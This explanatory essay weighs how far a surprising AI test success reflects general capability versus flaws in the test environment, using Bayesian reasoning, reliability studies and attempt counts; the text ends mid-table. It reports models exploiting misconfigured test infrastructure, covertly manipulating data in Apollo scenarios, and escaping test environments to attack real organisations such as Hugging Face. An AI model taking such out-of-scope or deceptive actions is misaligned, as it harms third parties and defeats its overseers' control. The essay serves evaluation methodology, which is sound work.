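# How much a surprising AI success says about general capability and how much about the test environment

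## What a surprising success can show

AI systems sometimes succeed at test tasks that nobody expected them to complete. Such a system may be more capable than observers had thought. Or the test may have contained a tool, permission or flaw that made the success possible, and the system would fail at a similar task elsewhere. Developers decide on releases, and forecasters revise their forecasts, partly based on how they interpret these successes.

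OpenAI's September 2024 system card for its o1 models, the safety report that accompanied their release, describes one such event (OpenAI, 2024). The target of a hacking exercise had failed to start, but the model o1-preview still obtained the answer through a misconfigured part of the test infrastructure. The exercise was one of more than a hundred "capture the flag" challenges, in which a competitor has to recover a hidden piece of text from a deliberately vulnerable system.

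Across the whole set, o1-preview did not appear to be a strong hacker. OpenAI gave it 12 attempts at each exercise, with up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt, and counted an exercise as solved if any attempt succeeded. The September card has two sets of scores, one for a near-final version of the model and one for the final version. OpenAI (2024) gave a third set for o1-preview in the December 2024 card for its successor, o1.

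| o1-preview, exercises solved | High school | Collegiate | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| September card, near-final version | 26.7% | 0% | 2.5% |
| September card, final version | 43.0% | 0% | 7.3% |
| December card | 50% | 25% | 16% |

OpenAI called the difference between the two cards slight and attributed it to an updated evaluation methodology. A rise from none to a quarter of the collegiate exercises is more than slight, but there were far fewer collegiate exercises than professional ones, so a few extra solutions may account for most of it. The episode with the broken target involved a version of o1-preview without the final safety training, which scored about as well as the final version did in September. Judging by those results, the model that got its answer out of a broken test could not solve any of the collegiate exercises, and OpenAI rated its cybersecurity risk as low.

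These scores are now out of date. By December 2026, the strongest models often complete software work that would take a skilled person a day or longer. The question that o1-preview raised arose again, with much higher stakes, in the July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### Model, scaffold, environment, affordance

The model is the trained network, a fixed architecture and a large set of numerical weights. A language model on its own only turns text into more text. To make it act, testers add a scaffold, which consists of the prompts, the tools and the control program that passes the model's output to those tools and feeds the results back. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues propose auditing the AI system, meaning the model together with its prompts, scaffold and databases. They do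 so because a system could gain some skill at cyberattacks if its prompt included the documentation for attack software, even if the model had none.

The environment is whatever the system acts on during the test, such as machines, files, accounts and network connections. An affordance is something that a particular environment lets a system do. The psychologist James Gibson coined the noun in *The Theory of Affordances* for what an environment offers an animal, for good or ill. He measured affordances relative to the animal, so a surface at the right height for an adult to sit on may be too high for a child.

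Gibson's point about affordances applies to the misconfiguration in OpenAI's infrastructure. The test's designers did not intend this affordance, and it was useful only to a system that could find it and work out what to do with it. A less persistent model might have reported that the target was down and stopped.

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of capability. Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do given any affordances. Contextual capabilities are what it can do right now, with the affordances it has. A system that knows how to browse the web but has no connection has the absolute capability to browse but not the contextual one. Reachable capabilities are the contextual ones plus whatever the system could do with further affordances it can obtain. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse to an online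 calculator. Giving a system more affordances expands its contextual and reachable capabilities but does not change its absolute ones. Testers usually have contextual capabilities in mind when they plan an exercise, but the o1-preview episode was a surprise about reachable ones.

Every result therefore comes from a combination of model, scaffold and environment. Asking whether the model or the environment was responsible means asking what would have happened if only one part was changed. OpenAI's two cards include several such changes, some of them unintentional.

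Under the same September evaluation, changing the model version raised the high-school score from 26.7 to 43 per cent. Between September and December, the model's name stayed the same but the evaluation method changed, and the professional score more than doubled. The evidence on scaffolds comes from METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous levels of autonomy, whose findings OpenAI summarised in the September card. On a basic scaffold, o1-preview did worse than publicly available models on METR's suite of multi-step tasks. METR then adapted the scaffold so that o1-preview advised other models and the agent chose among several options at each step. With these changes, o1-preview performed about as well as the best public model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models.

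That last finding complicates any attempt to divide the credit between a model and its environment. If a scaffold helps one model a great deal and another hardly at all, the gain depends on the combination of model and scaffold. The same is true of the broken exercise. If OpenAI had fixed the misconfiguration, even a highly skilled model couldn't have reached the answer that way. A much weaker model, given the same faulty test, would quite possibly have failed. If so, the success required both the flaw and the skill, and there is no fact about what percentage each contributed. Testers can still find out how often the skill would produce a success in other environments, and how many other models would have used the same flaw.

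OpenAI's account of the episode describes no such re-run. The closest it comes is a remark in the December card that OpenAI did not observe the same kind of behaviour on its cybersecurity tasks with o1. But the model and the evaluation method had both changed, and the card does not mention whether anyone had fixed the misconfiguration, so the absence of a repeat cannot be attributed to any one of the three.

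Even the version of the model may need specifying. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger thezvi complained that OpenAI had run many of the December tests on an earlier checkpoint (a saved stage of training) than the one it released. He quoted a poster, who was defending the company's results, as confirming this for the tests of dangerous capabilities. The system card described the version used in those tests as near-final. Going by the September figures, the gap between a near-final version and the final one can be large.

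### Four claims that rest on one incident

People may cite an incident like this one as evidence for any of four claims: that the system could do this in this setting, that it can do it reliably, that it is more capable in general, or that it is inclined to do such things. They can easily shift from one claim to another without noticing.

**One run is enough to show that a system could do a particular thing in a particular environment**, provided someone has read the log of its actions and can say what it did. The log of the o1-preview run supports the claim that the system obtained the answer through a misconfigured service, but not that it solved the exercise, which was not working. The claim would still hold if the system later failed to repeat the result, because it concerns only one occasion. That is enough for some purposes. A security team that learns of a hole in its infrastructure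 should close it whether the system would find it again one time in two or one time in a thousand.

A surprising success could still be luck. A program that typed characters at random would eventually produce a correct answer, but nobody would credit it with an ability. This is why, on a philosophical account cited in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), a system has a capability just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried".

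Showing that a system can do a task reliably requires repeated runs, first under identical conditions and then under slightly altered ones. OpenAI's 12-attempt scores don't establish reliability, because they credit a system for its best attempt. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) instead measures the probability that all of *k* runs at a task succeed. The two measures can differ greatly. For example, a system with a one-in-five chance of success on each independent attempt has a 93 per cent chance of at least one success in 12, but only about one chance in 3,000 of five successes in a row.

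Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, carried out this kind of testing on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They ran every task five times, then reworded the instructions, injected tool failures at a rate of 20 per cent, and changed the format of the tools and data. They measured consistency of outcome by averaging (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is a task's success rate. A task the agent always or never solves scores 1, one it solves half the time scores 0, and one it solves four times in five scores 0.36.

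Over those two years, accuracy rose a great deal but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Most models handled the injected faults well, but many did worse when the instructions were simply reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The study covers two benchmarks with one scaffold each, so the gap between accuracy and reliability may be a different size on other tasks. Still, it gives good reason not to assume that a model that has done a task once can do it reliably.

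*ResearchGym* (2026) tested an agent on AI research problems. The agent had occasional strong runs, but it beat the supplied baseline on the main part of the problem in only 1 of 15 complete runs. Anyone who saw only that run would have badly overestimated the agent.

**It is more capable in general.** This claim covers more than the one task, so the evidence has to come from success on many different kinds of task, not from repeating the same one. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a consistent pattern over groups of test items that share similar conditions. It warns against diagnosing a weakness from one failed item, because the failure may reflect an unstable output or an ambiguous question. The same caution surely applies to inferring a capability from one success.

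A standard model from educational testing helps to show what is missing. In the form that Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, set out, the probability of success on an item is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the ability of whoever takes the test, *b* is the difficulty of the item, and *a* is how sharply success depends on the difference between them. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half. A success on a hard item is evidence of a high *θ*, but only if *b* is known. After a surprise it usually is not. Nobody had measured the difficulty of the route that o1-preview took, and the difficulty of the exercise as designed is irrelevant to a system that did something else.

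This problem went beyond the one episode. According to OpenAI's September card, most of the solutions that o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini found were shortcuts the contest organisers had not foreseen, and in one case a simple technique solved a challenge meant to require an advanced one. A "professional" label on such an exercise overstates what the solution required. METR's broader suite provided better evidence of general capability at the time. On that suite, o1-preview did not exceed the best public model, though METR thought that more computing time per task or a small amount of further training would raise its results.

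**It is inclined to do such things.** Propensity is how likely a system is to do something it is able to do. How often the system does it depends on both propensity and ability, so a system that seldom exploits flaws in its tests may be well behaved or may be bad at finding them. To separate the two, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote questions so easy that ability would not limit the score. They also gave propensity a different curve from ability, because more ability never hurts in the formula above, whereas a tendency can be too weak or too strong for the task. For example, suppose a system must choose between a certain $10, an even chance of $30, and a 1 per cent chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average, at $15, but an over-cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one tries for the $500. The propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out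 tasks, and propensity and ability together predicted it better than either alone.

Instructions can also shift a propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) moves a model along a scale from −3 to +3 by changing its system prompt. The effect also appears in tests by Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, that OpenAI reported in December 2024. Apollo placed o1 in scenarios designed so that covert disobedience would serve its assigned goal. The model secretly manipulated data in 19 per cent of cases when strongly instructed to pursue that goal, and in 6 per cent when the goal was merely stated. Neither figure is a rate for ordinary use, but each is calculated from a known number of opportunities.

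The o1-preview episode has no such number. OpenAI judged the behaviour benign and within the range of troubleshooting it expects of its models, but also said it reflected "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking". Instrumental convergence is the tendency of systems with very different goals to seek the same useful means, such as access and resources. Both descriptions fit the log. But the target was not working during the run, so the run doesn't show what o1-preview would have done with a working one. OpenAI also did not report how many times the model met a broken exercise and gave up.

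## Work out how far one event should move a belief

Anyone who reads about an episode like o1-preview's already has some view of how capable such systems are. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which the episode should change that view. In its odds form, the rule is

odds of *H* after the evidence = odds of *H* before × P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | not *H*)

Here *H* is a hypothesis, such as "this model is a general jump in capability", and *E* is the evidence, such as an unexpected success. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20 per cent means odds of 0.25, or 1 to 4. P(*E* | *H*) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, and the update is the change in belief that this ratio justifies.

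The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates the likelihood ratio with medical screening. The ratio is the rate of positive results among sick people divided by the rate among healthy people. If a test flags 90 per cent of the sick and 30 per cent of the healthy, the ratio for a positive result is only 3, however much the result alarms the patient.

How far an event should move a belief depends on how much more likely the event is if the belief is true than if it is false, not on how surprising the event is. Suppose an event has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if the model is a jump in capability, and the same chance if it isn't. The event would be astonishing, but the likelihood ratio is 1, so nobody should change their mind about the model. Improbable evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than probable evidence only if the hypothesis makes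 both equally likely. Many improbable things also aren't surprising. Baras and Na'aman, in *What Makes Something Surprising?*, give the example of the exact distance between a reader's face and the screen, which nobody finds remarkable even though it could not have been predicted.

### A worked example

In an invented example, an observer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model is a general jump in capability. The model then succeeds at a hard test. The observer judges that the probability of success was 0.6 if the model is a jump and 0.05 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 12, so the odds of a jump rise from 0.25 to 3, and the probability from 20 to 75 per cent.

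Now suppose the observer knew all along that the environment contained an easy route to the answer, such as a misconfigured service. The probability of success is then 0.8 for a model that is a jump in capability and 0.5 for one that is not. The likelihood ratio is 1.6, and belief in a jump rises only to 29 per cent.

Most of the difference comes from the chance that an ordinary model would succeed, which the easy route raises tenfold. Observers usually have the least basis for estimating this number. Without an easy route, changing it from 0.05 to 0.01 would raise the final belief from 75 to 94 per cent, and changing it to 0.15 would lower the final belief to 50 per cent. Testers can estimate the number by giving the same test to older models. If observers would have heard about a success in any of a thousand runs, both probabilities should be the chance of at least one success in a thousand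 runs.

Observers can also agree on the likelihood ratio and still reach very different probabilities. With a ratio of 12, someone who started at 5 per cent should finish at 39 per cent, and someone who started at 50 should finish at 92. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when experiments fix the likelihoods, any remaining dispute must come from the starting probabilities. After an AI incident the likelihoods are usually guesses too, so when two people disagree about what it means, it helps to find out whether they differ on the likelihoods, the starting probabilities or both.

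### Explaining away

Most observers do not know whether a test contained an easy route. Suppose our observer gives this a 30 per cent chance, whether or not the model is a jump in capability. It helps to imagine 1,000 tests with these probabilities.

| | Tests | Chance of success | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump, easy route | 60 | 0.8 | 48 |
| Jump, no easy route | 140 | 0.6 | 84 |
| No jump, easy route | 240 | 0.5 | 120 |
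| No jump, no easy route | 560 | 0.05 | 28 |

Of the 280 successes, 132 come from models that are a jump in capability, so an observer who sees a success should put the chance of a jump at 47 per cent. An easy route was present in 168 of the 280, so the observer should also raise the chance of an easy route from 30 to 60 per cent, and has therefore learned at least as much about the test as about the model.

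**An unexpected success is a reason to inspect the test.** In this example, a thorough inspection has a 60 per cent chance of finding an easy route. If it finds one, the observer's belief in a capability jump would fall from 47 to 29 per cent. If it finds none, that belief would rise to 75 per cent. Either result would change the observer's opinion a good deal, and reading a log usually takes little effort.

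The fall from 47 to 29 per cent is an example of explaining away. Wellman and Henrion (1993), in *Explaining 'explaining away'*, describe this as a pattern of reasoning in which confirming one cause of an event reduces the need to invoke others. Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, use the example of an island where several types of mosquito carry the same fever. A patient with the fever should suspect a bite from each type. Once a test shows that one type has bitten the patient, bites from the others become less likely. If a bite from that type always causes the fever, suspicion of the others should return to its level before the fever appeared. Similarly, if the easy route would have let any model succeed, finding it should return belief in a jump to its original 20 per cent.

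The philosopher Paul Horwich argued that all surprising events are improbable given what people assume about the circumstances, but more probable given some alternative assumption that is not extremely improbable. *A Surprise for Horwich* (2012) disputes this definition, as do Baras and Na'aman, who think that surprise also depends on what matters to the person. But Horwich's account fits unexpected test results well, because observers assume that the test worked as its designers intended, and the alternative, that the designers overlooked something, is seldom far-fetched.

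Even a small chance that the test is flawed can matter if a success would otherwise be very unlikely. Suppose that in a sound test, a model that is a jump in capability has a one in 1,000 chance of success, and one that is not has a one in 10,000 chance. If the test is certainly sound, a success has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises belief in a jump from 20 to 71 per cent. Now suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a flaw that would let either kind of model succeed half the time. After a success, the flaw is 95 per cent likely, and belief in a jump rises only to 23 per cent. Someone who had not considered the flaw would be "strictly confused", a term described in *Strictly confused*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital. It means that a person's observations are far less likely under their hypothesis than they expected them to be. This is a sign that the hypothesis is wrong, although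 rejecting it still requires a better one.

Explaining away does not always apply. Liefgreen, Tešić and Lagnado (2018), in *Explaining away*, give the condition for it, which in the case of the easy route is

P(success | neither) / P(success | route only) < P(success | jump only) / P(success | both)

The worked example meets this condition, because 0.05/0.5 is less than 0.6/0.8. But discovering a flaw can instead raise belief in a jump if only a very capable model could find and use the flaw. In a second example, an ordinary model succeeds with probability 0.05 whether or not the flaw is there, while a model that represents a jump succeeds with probability 0.1 without the flaw and 0.8 with it. If the other numbers stay the same, a success raises belief in a jump to 61 per cent, and discovering the flaw then raises it to 80 per cent. Wellman and Henrion recognised this opposite pattern too.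 Before dismissing a success because of a flaw, investigators therefore need to know how hard the flaw was to exploit.

The calculation also assumes that the two causes are independent. Cruz and colleagues note that if two types of mosquito rarely bite but nearly always bite together, evidence of one bite may raise suspicion of the other. Testers could create a similar link by giving wider permissions to the models they expect to be strongest. Easy routes would then be more common in tests of very capable models, so finding one would be weaker evidence against a jump in capability.

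When people learn that one possible cause of an event occurred, they tend not to lower their belief in the other causes enough. Liefgreen and colleagues told participants that a light bulb would turn on if at least one of two tossed coins landed heads. In one version, the first coin had a 20 per cent chance of heads and the second a 10 per cent chance. If the bulb is on, the probability that the first coin landed heads is 71 per cent. Learning that the second coin landed heads should return that probability to 20 per cent, a fall of 51 points, but participants lowered their estimates by only about 14 points on average. With two fair coins, the correct fall was 17 points, and the average estimate hardly changed. Some participants given the low probabilities had mixed up heads and tails, which may account for part of the error in that version, but no group lowered its estimates enough. If people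 treat AI incidents the same way, someone who reads about a startling success and later learns about the flaw behind it will probably remain too impressed.

### When one event should change a forecast

The blogger Scott Alexander has argued that dramatic events should usually change people's forecasts very little. One of his examples is the question of whether COVID began with a laboratory leak. Suppose a person thinks two theories are equally likely, one in which the chance of a pandemic from a laboratory leak is 33 per cent per decade and one in which it is 10 per cent. The person's forecast for the next decade is the average, about 21 per cent.

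If such a pandemic happens, the likelihood ratio is 3.3, and belief in the higher rate should rise from 50 to about 77 per cent. But the forecast for the following decade rises only to about 27.5 per cent. If no such pandemic happens, the forecast falls to about 20 per cent. Alexander concludes that anyone who would ban dangerous virology at 27.5 per cent should probably want to ban it at 20 as well. He applies the same reasoning to terrorism. A forecaster who had studied the record of attacks before September 2001 could have expected an enormous one every 50 years or so, and should not have changed that estimate much when one came.

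The forecast moves so little because both of Alexander's theories already allowed for the event. With other theories, it could move much more. Someone split evenly between 33 per cent and 1 per cent would start with a forecast of 17 per cent and move to 32 per cent after the event. In the worked example without an easy route, one success should raise the forecast for a second, equally hard test from 16 to 46 per cent, because one hypothesis makes success twelve times as likely as the other. Alexander's argument is strongest when forecasters have a long record to draw on, and weakest when they are choosing between very different theories.

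Alexander lists several exceptions. People may still need to respond to the event, as they would send aid after a hurricane. A dramatic event may remind them to consider data that has accumulated since they last thought about the question. It may also reveal a deeper flaw in their model of the world, or they may have thought it so unlikely that even one occurrence justifies a large update. Some questions are also not about rates. Someone whose spouse cheats at the first opportunity has learned something about the spouse, and should not average it into a long-run frequency. He also grants that shocking events help people act together, because everyone who was already worried can see that others are worried too.

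**Events thought nearly impossible.** Few AI incidents should qualify for this exception. A forecaster who knew how often o1-preview solved hacking exercises by unforeseen shortcuts would have given a decent probability to a shortcut through the test infrastructure. By the time of the incident involving Hugging Face in July 2026, forecasters had even less reason to treat such events as nearly impossible. Anyone who still did should make a large update, but partly about their own forecasting. People who had never thought about the question can also reasonably update more than specialists, since they had no earlier estimate that allowed for the event.

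**Events that reveal a flaw in people's understanding.** Many AI incidents do this, but the flaw is often in people's understanding of the test. Before the o1-preview episode, a tester might have assumed that a model could not solve an exercise whose target was down. A single run refuted that assumption and gave anyone using similar infrastructure good reason to revise their view of what their own tests measured. It was much weaker evidence about the model's general capability.

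Alexander's argument relies on rates staying roughly constant. He says terrorist attacks continued after 2001 at about the same pace as before, and his example of an event that reveals a deeper flaw involves a group that has just changed its methods. But AI developers replace their models every few months, and each new model may behave differently from the last. Accuracy rose a great deal over the two years that Rabanser and colleagues studied, so a failure rate measured at the start would have been badly out of date by the end.

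A short record makes each new case count for more. If 40 of 100 past cases had some feature, one more case with that feature raises the share from 40 to 40.6 per cent. If only four cases are relevant, because only four involve the current generation of models, and one of them had the feature, one more raises the share from 25 to 40 per cent. AI incidents therefore justify larger updates than mass shootings, another of Alexander's examples. The short record also makes the new estimate less certain, so the next few cases could easily reverse it.

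### Repeated surprises in the same direction

Alexander wants people to make their forecasts before the dramatic event. In a 2023 essay on how worried people should be about a catastrophe caused by AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith worked out what forecasting in advance commits them to. He had noticed that many people became much more worried whenever a new model came out, even though they could have predicted that better models were coming.

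The average of all the possible changes to a belief, weighted by their probabilities, must be zero. Carlsmith points out that you can still sometimes predict the direction of your next update, although people often sum up the rule as saying you never should be able to. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that a candidate has won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, should expect to become more confident. The 99 per cent chance of a one-point rise is exactly balanced by the 1 per cent chance of a 99-point fall. Similarly, the observer in the worked example should expect the inspection to lower belief in a jump, because there is a 60 per cent chance of finding an easy route. But the possible fall to 29 per cent and the possible rise to 75 per cent, weighted by their probabilities, average out at the original 47 per cent.

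Carlsmith's AI example concerns GPT-6, then a future model. Suppose a person is 80 per cent sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, they will put the probability of catastrophe at 50 per cent, and if it is not, at 10 per cent. Their probability today should then be 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 42 per cent. If they say 10 per cent today, they are being inconsistent. They have left out how they expect to react to GPT-6, perhaps because a model that does not exist yet feels unreal.

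This reasoning also limits how often large increases should happen. Suppose a belief has probability *p* now and a chance *q* of later rising to *x* times *p*. Those cases alone contribute *q* × *x* × *p* to its expected future probability. That expected probability has to equal *p*, so *q* cannot be more than 1/*x*. Nobody should think it more than 50 per cent likely that their probability for something will double, or more than 10 per cent likely that it will rise tenfold.

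Someone might raise their probability of a general jump in capability from 5 to 10 per cent after one incident, to 20 after a second and to 40 after a third. By their own original estimate, the chance of ever reaching 40 per cent was at most one in eight. They may have been unlucky, or they may have started too low. After three surprises in the same direction, they should seriously consider that they started too low. Instead of waiting for a fourth incident, they should ask how likely it is and what they would believe after it, and work that into their estimate now.

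People should also check whether they ever update downwards. In Alexander's example, the forecast rises by about six points after a disaster and falls by less than two after a quiet decade, and these changes balance out because quiet decades are much more common. Someone who revises their forecast only when an incident makes the news will miss the small downward updates, so their estimate will creep up even if the risk hasn't changed.

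A run of updates in one direction can still be reasonable. Carlsmith describes a boat on a river that has an 80 per cent chance of ending in a waterfall. One waterfall in ten is fatal, so the risk of death is 8 per cent. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign a mile downstream. The passengers should expect not to see the sign, and if they don't, they should raise their estimate of the risk to 10 per cent. They can foresee this small rise, but a jump to 50 per cent would mean they had reasoned badly either before or after it.

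Carlsmith applied the test to his own estimates from 2021, when he had put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5 per cent and the probability of sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65 per cent. These figures implied that, if such systems arrived, he would be about 92 per cent confident that things would turn out fine. He realised that he expected to be far more frightened than that, and soon more than doubled his estimate of the probability of catastrophe. He advises people in this position to say "oops" and move to the better number, rather than hold it down to stay consistent with the old one.

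The principle applies only if the later belief will be sensible. Someone who is afraid of flying knows they will overestimate the chance of a crash once they are on the plane, and Carlsmith agrees that they should not raise their estimate in advance. Whether forecasters should adjust their estimates now to match how they expect to react to the next AI incident depends on how well people judge vivid events.

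### Overreacting and underreacting

One reason to distrust a strong reaction is the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. *Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) describes an experiment in which 152 people judged whether each of five letters, including K and R, appeared more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them, presumably because it is easier to think of words by their first letter. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that vivid events have a similar effect, and gave two examples from familiar experience that they did not test. A driver who sees an overturned car will temporarily think an accident more likely, and a film about an accidental nuclear war can make a real one seem more likely.

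Read the Sequences' *Availability* reports firmer evidence from a 1978 study by Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues. Participants thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many. They also thought homicide was more common than suicide, when suicide was twice as common. These errors are about general frequencies, so they don't show how far a single report moves people's beliefs. But they suggest that researchers will overestimate how typical their field's strangest incidents are when those incidents are also its best-known results.

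Memorable events can also make people underestimate future ones. Tversky and Kahneman quote a study of people living on flood plains, who seemed to treat the worst flood they had recently experienced as the upper limit of what could happen. An evaluator who prepares only for a repeat of the last incident makes the same mistake.

In *Conservatism in human information processing* (2013, a reprint of work from the 1960s), the psychologist Ward Edwards found that people's opinions change in an orderly way and roughly in proportion to what Bayes' rule requires, but often by too little. It takes two to five observations to change someone's mind as much as one should. In the worked example, a likelihood ratio of 12 would then have the effect of a ratio between 1.6 and 3.5, and belief in a jump would rise from 20 per cent to between 29 and 46 per cent, instead of 75. Edwards thought this happened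 mainly because people had trouble combining evidence, since they understood each piece well enough on its own.

Some of this caution may be justified. *The importance of being conservative* shows that people become too confident when they apply Bayes' rule to possibly unreliable data as if it were reliable, or when they treat related pieces of evidence as independent. Both problems are common with AI incidents. A dozen news stories about one episode are a single piece of evidence, and the first account may leave out the flaw in the test. In the worked example, allowing for a possible easy route lowered the correct answer from 75 to 47 per cent, almost exactly what the milder form of Edwards's conservatism would have given. A cautious observer would have been about right without doing the calculation, but the same habit would mislead them once an inspection had ruled out an easy route.

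Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, offer a way to reconcile the two errors. They suggest that people usually know which way news should move their beliefs but are unsure how far, so they move by a middling amount, which is too much when the evidence is weak and too little when it is strong. In their first experiment, 500 participants saw one card from one of two decks with different mixtures of spades and diamonds, and estimated which deck it came from. When the mixtures were almost the same, people reacted as if the card were about twice as informative as it was. They overreacted to cards with a likelihood ratio below 1.5 and underreacted at ratios of 2 and above.

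The pattern also appeared in less artificial settings. Basketball fans overreacted to a basket in the first quarter of a game, when it is weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted to one in the fourth. Augenblick and colleagues found similar results in betting on about 260,000 sporting events and in about 20 years of stock-index option prices. None of this involved AI, but AI incidents fit the theory's conditions well. Most people can tell that a surprising success should raise their opinion of a model, but very few can say by how much. If the theory holds here, they will overreact to a success that came through an easy route and underreact to one that survives careful inspection.

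The direction of the error may also depend on the question. *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2024) reports that people given the same information updated too little when judging the underlying state of affairs and too much when forecasting what would happen next. In Alexander's example, one pandemic should move belief in the higher rate by 27 points and the forecast by only six. After an AI incident, someone with the bias Fan and colleagues found might hardly change their view of the model's general capability, yet become far too sure that another incident is coming.

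Forecasters can check whether they overreact or underreact to news with a method that Augenblick and colleagues used on the market data. They measured a probability's movement as the sum of its squared changes, and its uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at even odds and zero once the answer is known. For someone who updates correctly, total movement should equal the total fall in uncertainty on average. Suppose a forecaster starts at 50 per cent, moves to 80 after one incident, to 30 after a critical log analysis, to 90 after another incident, and finally to 100 when the answer turns out to be yes. The movement adds up to 0.71, nearly three times the initial uncertainty of 0.25. An excess on one question could be chance, but a forecaster whose record shows the same excess over dozens of questions is overreacting.

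## Count the attempts and ask why this one was reported

The o1-preview run with the broken target was one of more than 1,200 attempts at OpenAI's hacking exercises. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

where (1 − *p*)^*n* is the chance that every attempt fails. Something that happens once in a thousand attempts therefore has a 70 per cent chance of turning up at least once in 1,200.

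### What one success in many attempts shows

Suppose an observer is trying to decide whether a model succeeds at some task once in 1,000 attempts or once in 10,000. The observer then hears that the model succeeded.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success at 1 in 1,000 | Chance of at least one success at 1 in 10,000 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 10 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 9.6 |
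| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 6.6 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 1.6 |

Suppose a model's success rate on a task is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. One success in one attempt favours the higher rate 10 to 1. At least one success in 10,000 attempts favours it only about 1.6 to 1, because a model with the lower rate would probably have succeeded at least once too.

If the observer learns that there was exactly one success in 10,000 attempts, the evidence instead favours the lower rate by about 800 to 1. A model with the higher rate should have succeeded about ten times, and its chance of succeeding only once is about 1 in 2,200. For a model with the lower rate, that chance is 37 per cent. A single success supports the higher rate if there were fewer than roughly 2,560 attempts, and the lower rate if there were more.

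People can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same log, depending on how much of it they have heard about. After a surprising success, an observer should first ask how many attempts the testers made and how many succeeded. Without both numbers, the observer should assume that the report means "at least one success in however many attempts they made". In the earlier example of a hard test, one success raised belief in a capability jump from 20 to 75 per cent. If the testers had made ten independent attempts and would have reported any success, the same report should raise it only to 38 per cent, and with 50 attempts only to 21 per cent.

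The count of successes also has to be complete. If reviewers notice only half the successes, finding exactly one in 10,000 attempts favours the lower rate by 9 to 1 instead of 800 to 1.

### When attempts are not independent

Attempts often share a cause of success, such as a flaw in the test. In an extreme case, 10,000 attempts might be 100 batches of 100, with every attempt in a batch succeeding or failing together. The model then had only 100 independent chances, and "at least one success" favours the higher rate by 9.6 to 1, almost as strongly as a success on a single attempt. A batch with 100 successes should also count as only one success. When attempts are dependent, a long run of failures or successes is weaker evidence than it looks.

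It is not always obvious what to count as an attempt. In July 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed a run in which a model scanned about 9,000 systems on the internet and got into one. That is one success in one attempt if each run counts as an attempt, or one in about 9,000 if each scanned system does, although scanning a system takes much less effort than attacking it. The per-run figure is more relevant to someone worried about what a run might do, and the per-system figure to the owner of a randomly chosen system.

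### Disclosures that came with a count

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The review found three incidents in which a model had gained access to an outside organisation's real systems. One incident involved four runs and the other two involved one each, for a total of six runs, or about one in 23,500.

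That first count was too low. In August, Anthropic came across transcripts that its search had missed and found a fourth incident in them, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity.

Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million, a rate almost 3,000 times lower than the first one. The rate fell because many of the added transcripts came from tests and training that had nothing to do with hacking, where such an incident was never likely, not because the models had become safer. A narrower denominator gives a higher rate. Anthropic also built a simulated exercise, modelled on the incidents, whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Its model Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of those runs. That figure is the better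 starting point for predicting what Mythos 5 would do in another badly configured test, although a simulation may not match the real thing. One in 69 million is closer to the rate across Anthropic's testing and training as a whole.

Further attempts also changed how Anthropic interpreted one incident. An internal research model had stopped its attack once it concluded that its target was real, and in July Anthropic gave this as one reason for cautious optimism. Anthropic later re-ran the model from points within the same transcript, and in most runs it continued the attack. Anthropic now thinks the original outcome may have been lucky.

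The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident that July. According to its *Incident Report*, it had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, deliberately giving them internet access. It logged 19 actions that went beyond the bounds of the test and affected or targeted real people and organisations.

| | Runs | Runs with an out-of-bounds action | Out-of-bounds actions |
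|---|---|---|---|
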